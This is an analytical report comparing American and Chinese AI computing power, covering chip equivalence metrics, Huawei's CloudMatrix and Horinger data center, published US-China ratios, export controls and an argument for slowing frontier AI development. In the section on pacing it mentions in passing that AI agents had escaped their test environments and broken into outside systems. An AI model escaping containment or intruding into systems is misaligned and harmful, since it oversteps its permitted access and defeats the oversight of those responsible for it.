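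The H20 and Huawei's two main chips, the 910B and 910C, look much stronger when compared by memory bandwidth. The 910B has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the 910C has 3.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| Chip | Units in ChinaTalk's count | H100e | Number of H100s with the same memory bandwidth |
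|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,352 | 224,000 | 1.79 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 621,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 287,000 |
| Total | 2.75 million | 924,000 | 2.69 million |

ChinaTalk nevertheless counts memory as a weakness of Huaweiopolis, because it expects the country's chips to spend much of their time waiting for data. Memory is a weakness of a single 910C compared with a B200, which reads memory 2.5 times as fast. But the two countries have equal total computing power, and the 910C has slightly more memory bandwidth per unit of computing power than the B200. The H20 has more than seven times as much as the B200. If Huaweiopolis's 6.5 million weak chips are all H20s, the country has about five times Nvidiana's total memory bandwidth. It should therefore be good at inference, provided it can spread the work over that many chips.

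Memory bandwidth would not be a reliable unit either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests in which chips served one user at a time with small models. The H100 reached only 27 percent of its rated bandwidth, while the much cheaper L4 reached 81 percent.

The H100-equivalent also understates the H200, which counts as 1.0 H100e, the same as the H100. The two chips have the same computing die, but the H200 has more and faster memory, as the Institute for Progress explains, and is better at inference.

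### Connections between chips

When many chips train one model, they must repeatedly exchange results before continuing. Data moves more slowly between chips than between a chip and its own memory. In a server with eight B200s, the chips can together read 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4, according to both ChinaTalk and a data sheet from NVIDIA (2026).

Adding chips to a cluster speeds up training less and less, because the chips also have to exchange data. Suppose that in each training step, a cluster calculates for 0.8 seconds and exchanges data for 0.2 seconds. A second cluster with the same H100e total but connections half as fast takes 0.8 plus 0.4 seconds, or 20 percent longer. Doubling the second cluster's chips cuts the calculation to 0.4 seconds but leaves the exchange at 0.4, so the cluster becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Developers can hide some of the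 delay by calculating and exchanging data at the same time.

ChinaTalk also warns that slow connections can stop a model from learning properly, because updates arrive late. This can happen if chips keep computing without waiting for one another. In the usual training method they wait, so a slow network slows training but doesn't affect how well the model learns.

Some Ascend servers have slow connections between chips. *MindVL* (2025) reports that the Ascend chips used to train the model it describes exchange data at 64 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's NVLink reaches 900 gigabytes per second.

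Software is a further handicap. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) finds that the Ascend version of vLLM, a popular program for inference, has only some of the features of the Nvidia version.

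### How much do Huawei's chips deliver?

ChinaTalk's reply says the 910C is slightly worse than the H20 for training. This is unlikely given ChinaTalk's own weights, which give the 910C five times the H20's computing power. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* also says the 910C matches the H800 in raw speed.

Poor efficiency can't close a gap that large. Huawei reported using about 30 percent of its chips' rated speed when it trained a model on roughly 6,000 Ascends, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). At 30 percent, a 910C performs about 234 trillion 16-bit operations per second. An H20 can't exceed 148 trillion even at full speed. ChinaTalk's claim could be true only of projects in which failures and software problems waste much of the 910C's time.

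For inference, the evidence is roughly in line with the 910C's weight of 0.77. DeepSeek's tests gave it 60 percent of an H100's performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. Huawei reports a better result in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Each 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second with a DeepSeek model, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek got from each H800. Huawei had a strong incentive to tune this test carefully, and the two services didn't handle identical requests.

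On paper, Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. In Cunningham's model, it is only about three times as fast for inference, but 8 to 10 times as fast as either the 950DT or Huawei's 910C for training. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore undervalues the 950DT for inference and overvalues it for training.

If Cunningham is right, a 910C is worth only 0.25 to 0.31 H100e in training. Reducing the 910B's weight by the same proportion would cut the Ascend chips' contribution to ChinaTalk's count from 701,000 H100e to between 228,000 and 285,000. China's total for training would then be about 2.4 million H100e. These ratios come from a model with many assumptions, so the result is rough.

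Weaker chips may still be able to train large models, but more slowly. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, probably on chips similar to the 910B. If so, the cluster had only about 17,000 H100e. LongCat is well behind the leading models, but it is evidence against ChinaTalk's conclusion that a country with weak chips can't train large models. Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days. The same number of GB300s could theoretically do it in five days.

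### CloudMatrix 384

On the problem of weak chips, Huang said that "Huawei is a networking company". The best example is CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 910Cs so closely that they can work almost like one machine. It fills 16 racks, four of which contain only switches. Huawei's paper reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server.

Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, connects 72 Blackwell chips. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others in its rack, but only 50 to chips in other racks. In Huawei's CloudMatrix, each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second to any of the other 383, according to Epoch AI. Connecting so many chips at that speed helps with models made of many specialized parts, called experts, because Huawei can spread the experts over hundreds of chips.

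Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, compare the two systems:

| | CloudMatrix 384 compared with GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times as many |
| 16-bit computing power | about 1.7 times as much |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times as much |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times as much |
| Power use | 4.1 times as much |

Each CloudMatrix needs 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 chips in 2022 but never produced it, because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

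Huawei's defenders say the fair comparison is between whole systems. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that China doesn't need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can organize weaker chips well enough. A reader made the same argument in a comment on ChinaTalk's article, and another added that Chinese developers design their models to need less memory bandwidth.

CloudMatrix supports Huang's claim that plentiful energy can make up for inefficient chips, but this works only if China has enough of them. Matching the computing power of one NVL72 takes about 230 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's total output in 2026 to be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues themselves describe China as short of silicon, not power.

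Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI warns that the chips can't all communicate at full speed at once, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge this.

### How concentrated are China's chips?

A national total also doesn't show how many chips a developer can use together. The best evidence comes from Huawei's data center campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied for Epoch AI using satellite images. They estimated its computing power in several steps:

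1. They measured the cooling equipment outside four buildings, calculated how much heat it could remove, and concluded that the buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapor above cooling towers and fans that blurred because they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier.

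The result is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The images can't show which chips are inside, so the mix depends on Epoch AI's sales estimates.

Horinger therefore has just under 3 percent of ChinaTalk's 2.84 million H100e, or between 1 and 5 percent across the interval. But this compares Horinger's current capacity with a total for the end of 2025, when only one building was running. That building had about 19,000 H100e, or 0.7 percent of the total. Horinger's current share of the Chinese government's figure for September 2026, 2.62 million H100e, is about 3 percent.

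Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The largest known sites each hold only a few percent of the country's computing power. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much as Horinger and equal to 40 percent of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

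Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will raise Horinger's computing power to 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and that another will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

The campus is already large enough to train models like Meituan's LongCat. Under Cunningham's assumptions about efficiency and lost time, its current chips could complete LongCat's final training run in about 6 to 11 days if Huawei gave the whole site to one customer and could make the three buildings work as a single cluster.

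## How does China's total compare with that of the United States, and what follows for policy?

By ChinaTalk's count, the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China at the end of 2025, or eight times as much if you leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap has probably widened since. A comparison for the end of 2026 puts the United States at about eight times China's total with rented chips and 11 times without them.

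### China's share of the world total

ChinaTalk's upper estimate of China's computing power, 2.8 million H100e, is 14 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. ChinaTalk assumed that American users had access to most of the rest, which would put the United States ahead by about 6 to 1.

Epoch AI has since directly estimated that the United States held about 75 percent of the world's leading AI capacity at the end of 2025, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). If the world total was 20 million H100e, the United States had about 15 million, which is 5.3 times ChinaTalk's total for China and 8.2 times the 1.82 million ChinaTalk counted inside China.

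The world total has roughly doubled since then. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, by Epoch AI's July 2026 figures, more than 60 very large data centers, running or under construction, represent about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. This implies a world total of about 44 million. That estimate is rough, because the 12 million seems to include unfinished sites, but it is consistent with earlier growth. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate 20 million would have become 40 million by the end of July.

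ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e and the world total of 44 million are for different dates, so they can't be compared directly. China's industry ministry reported the equivalent of 2.21 million H100e inside the country at the end of June. Adding ChinaTalk's 1.03 million rented H100e gives 3.2 million, or 7 percent of the world total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Chinese companies have had half a year since ChinaTalk's estimate to rent more.

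Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips go. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. China has a larger share of the number of chips, 18 percent, because it relies on weaker ones. In the first half of 2026, the American share of new computing power rose to 78 percent.

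Ten percent of 44 million would be 4.4 million H100e, twice what the ministry counted in June. Either Epoch AI's two sets of figures don't cover the same chips, or the customs records show many chips that the ministry misses. This difference is a reason not to rely heavily on any single ratio.

### Pilz and Khan's comparison for the end of 2026

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan compared the computing power that the two countries would have at the end of the year. They counted it in three ways:

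| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| Chips located in each country | about 11 to 1 |
| Chips each country's users have access to, including rented ones | 8.1 to 1 |
| Chips available to the top five developers | 10 to 1 |

The ratio for developers has an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The American lead is 6.2 to 1 when measured in memory bandwidth instead of computing speed.

Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese companies rent about 670,000 B300-equivalents (B300e) abroad, a third of all the computing power they can use. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents (H100e) per B300e, that is about 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e. King's lower bound for rented chips was 670,000 H100e, less than half of that.

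Their ratios can be turned back into totals, assuming that the B300e also compares 8-bit speeds:

1. If 670,000 B300e is a third of what Chinese companies can use, the whole is about 2.0 million B300e, or 4.6 to 5.0 million H100e.
2. The other two thirds are inside China: 1.34 million B300e, or 3.1 to 3.4 million H100e.
3. Eleven times that amount is 14.7 million B300e in the United States, or 34 to 37 million H100e.
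4. American users have 8.1 times as much as Chinese users, which is 16.3 million B300e, or 37 to 41 million H100e.

Counting by user raises China's total by half but the American total by only about a tenth, so the ratio of American to Chinese computing power falls from 11 to 8.1.

These totals fit the earlier counts well. Adding a year of new chips to ChinaTalk's figure gave 3.3 to 3.6 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, and the Institute for Progress put the total including rented chips at 4.6 million. Pilz and Khan count at least 50% more rented chips than ChinaTalk did for the end of 2025.

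### Why published ratios differ

Other published ratios are mostly lower than 11 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the US share of total computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) uses a ratio of 9 to 1.

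| Source | Date of the figure | What it counts | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | Total capacity | 6.4 to 1 |
| ChinaTalk, with Epoch AI's American share | End of 2025 | China's chips, including rented ones | 5.3 to 1 |
| The same | End of 2025 | Only chips inside China | 8.2 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | 2022 to 2026 | Where new chips ended up | 7.2 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | Total computing power | 9 to 1 |
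| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Total capacity | 7 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | Chips used, including rented ones | 8.1 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026 | Chips in each country | 11 to 1 |

Pilz and Khan's US-to-China ratio of 11 to 1 and Epoch AI's ratio of 7.2 to 1 both count computing power by where it is located, and they differ mainly because of their estimates for China. Applying Epoch AI's shares to a world total of 44 million H100e gives about 32 million in the United States in mid-2026, in line with the 34 to 37 million Pilz and Khan expect at the end of that year. But it gives 4.4 million in China, about a third more than Pilz and Khan expect there at the end of the year.

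The ratio between developers can differ from the ratio between countries, because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading developers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted in all of China at the end of 2025. Understanding AI cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry.

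The American lead is smaller in memory bandwidth because China's H20s and Huawei chips have a lot of bandwidth relative to their computing speed. For AI agents, though, H100-equivalents may understate the American lead. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The chips sold most recently are evidently much better at running agents, and most of them go to the United States.

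The ratio of American to Chinese computing power also varies much more for new chips than for the whole stock. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no American AI chips exported or smuggled to China, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. Approving exports of the B30A, a version of Blackwell for China, would cut that to less than 4 times. The institute made these estimates before the Trump administration decided against exporting the chip.

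### Limits on China's total and on single chips

ChinaTalk wants the US government to have a reliable estimate of China's AI computing power because, without one, nobody can tell how well export controls work or how far ahead the United States is. Zakaria hopes the government already has one in secret. A December 2025 proposal shows why the estimate would need to be precise.

That month John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposing to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of American capacity. He warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", meaning that China could buy huge numbers of chips each weak enough to be legal. He also took memory and network bandwidth into account, according to ChinaTalk.

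The United States had 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the cap would have been 1.5 million. By ChinaTalk's estimate, China was already above it, with 12 percent of the US total excluding rented chips and 19 percent including them. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for China's total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is 12 to 32 percent of the US total.

By the end of 2026, whether China was over the cap would depend on the counting method. Pilz and Khan's ratio of 11 to 1 puts China at 9 percent of the American total, just under the cap, while their ratio of 8.1 to 1 puts it at 12 percent, which is over. The cap would also rise as American companies built more data centers. On Pilz and Khan's figures, it would be 3.4 to 4.1 million H100e by then, more than twice what it was a year earlier.

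Moolenaar dropped the cap from the SCALE Act, a bill introduced in April 2026. The bill would allow exports only of chips with up to 110 percent of the performance of the best chips China can make at scale. This limit is easier to check than the cap, because a regulator needs to know what Huawei's best chip can do rather than how many chips smugglers have brought in.

If the limit is based on 8-bit speed and the 910C is the best Chinese chip, American companies could sell chips worth up to 0.85 H100e. That would rule out the H200 and allow the H20. If the limit also covers memory bandwidth, the H20 would be ruled out too, because it reads 4.0 terabytes per second, more than the 3.5 that is 110 percent of the 910C's rate. Using the Ascend 950 as the reference would lower the limit on 8-bit speed to 0.56 H100e.

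ChinaTalk prefers the bill to the cap because it thinks the quality and concentration of the best chips matter more for building leading models than the total. But a limit on each chip doesn't limit how many China buys, so it doesn't solve the problem in Moolenaar's letter. If the limit covered only speed, for example, China could still buy unlimited H20s to run models. The threshold would also rise whenever Huawei improved its chips, so American companies could always sell something slightly better.

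The SCALE Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

### Could the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack, of the research organization Forethought, uses the 9-to-1 ratio to argue that the United States could slow the development of its most advanced AI with little harm to its strategic position. The article appeared in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into outside systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for "pacing the frontier".

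By pacing, Parrack means running research and development below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack takes the safety benefits for granted and asks whether pacing would cost the United States its lead over China. The argument has four parts:

1. Pacing may cost little speed. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks.
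2. It buys time to protect the laboratories from spies. A lead is worth little if China can steal a model or distill it, which means training another model on its answers.
3. More computing power speeds up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its chips.
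4. The United States could also run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy and if necessary in the military.

Parrack's figures fit a rule in which research speed grows with the square root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. Under that rule, an American laboratory that used only 2 of its 3.5 units for research would still work 1.4 times as fast as a Chinese one with 1 unit.

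Parrack calls 9 to 1 a minimum for the US advantage in deployment. If China has 1 unit of computing power, the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much.

This assumes that both countries get equally good work out of each chip. Running models depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Pilz and Khan put the US lead at 6.2 to 1, so the US advantage in AI workers could be closer to six to one than nine to one. Better chips and software for agents could instead increase that advantage.

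Parrack also considers three objections: that China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, that export controls might fail while the United States slows down, and that China might pull ahead by accident.

Pooling matters because the largest training runs need ever more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think a comparable run could take millions by 2030. If five Chinese developers had 1 unit of computing power each and an American laboratory had 3.5, the Chinese government could merge the five into a project with 5 units. By the square-root rule, that project's research would be about 1.2 times as fast as the American laboratory's.

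The result depends on the gap between individual developers. Pilz and Khan estimate a ratio of 10 to 1 for the top five developers in each country. If computing power were spread evenly among them, each American laboratory would have 10 units and the merged Chinese project would have 5. Even at the low end of their interval, 6 to 1, each American laboratory would have slightly more than the merged project. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 is therefore a cautious assumption for the claim about research speed, but it makes pooling look more dangerous than Pilz and Khan's estimate does.

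Pooling would also be hard in practice. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another. About a third of the computing power they use is abroad, where their government can't simply reassign it, and the largest known sites in China each hold only a few percent of the country's total.

A failure of export controls would weaken Parrack's argument more. If the overall lead shrank to 4 to 1, the same calculation would give the United States 7 times China's computing power for deployment instead of 17 times. According to the Institute for Progress's estimate, a single decision about one chip could have lowered the ratio for new chips to that level for a year. The ratio for the whole stock would take longer to change, but not much longer, because the world's stock more than triples each year.

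The danger of falling behind by accident depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months, which a long slowdown could use up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill or steal. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. But Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that analysts also credit Chinese developers with using their chips more efficiently. A US slowdown would do less to hold back those gains.

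### Are the export controls working?

The size of the gap suggests that the export controls are working. King wrote in May 2026 that on the whole they "appear to be working". Feith calls them a significant reason why China's best chips are falling further behind, and says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best Chinese ones. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's also supports this view.

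The ratio alone can't show how much of the gap is due to export controls, because American technology companies also have far more money to spend. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Chan attributed the shortage at Chinese AI laboratories to both export controls and limited capital. The Institute for Progress's comparison is better evidence that the controls have an effect, because it changes only the export rules, and the ratio is 31 under one set of rules and less than 4 under another. But it assumes that Chinese companies could pay for all the chips they were allowed to buy.

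ChinaTalk's count also supports the opposite reading, that China is getting around the controls on a large scale. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52 percent of its total for China. Epoch AI's range for smuggling would put the share between about half and two thirds. King estimates that renting alone could already be increasing China's AI computing power by more than 60 percent.

Without any smuggled or rented chips, China would have had 1.37 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the American lead would have been about 11 to 1 instead of 5.3 to 1. By this measure, smuggling and renting cut the lead in half but still left it large. The calculation somewhat exaggerates their effect, because Chinese companies that couldn't smuggle or rent would have tried harder to get chips in other ways.

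Reducing smuggling takes better enforcement of existing rules, but restricting rentals required a new one. If the November 2026 rule ended all Chinese rentals abroad, Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 to 1 would rise to about 12 to 1, even if no American customer took over the chips.

Anthropic presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls and kept its lead in computing power. In the other, it has left the loopholes open and Chinese companies have caught up. Tighter controls would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

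The United States has 5 to 11 times as much AI computing power as China, but so far its best models are only months ahead. RAND explains that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train leading models, so a country with much less can still build good ones. RAND thinks China's shortage hurts more when the country tries to deploy AI widely, test many approaches, support many competing companies or sell AI services abroad.
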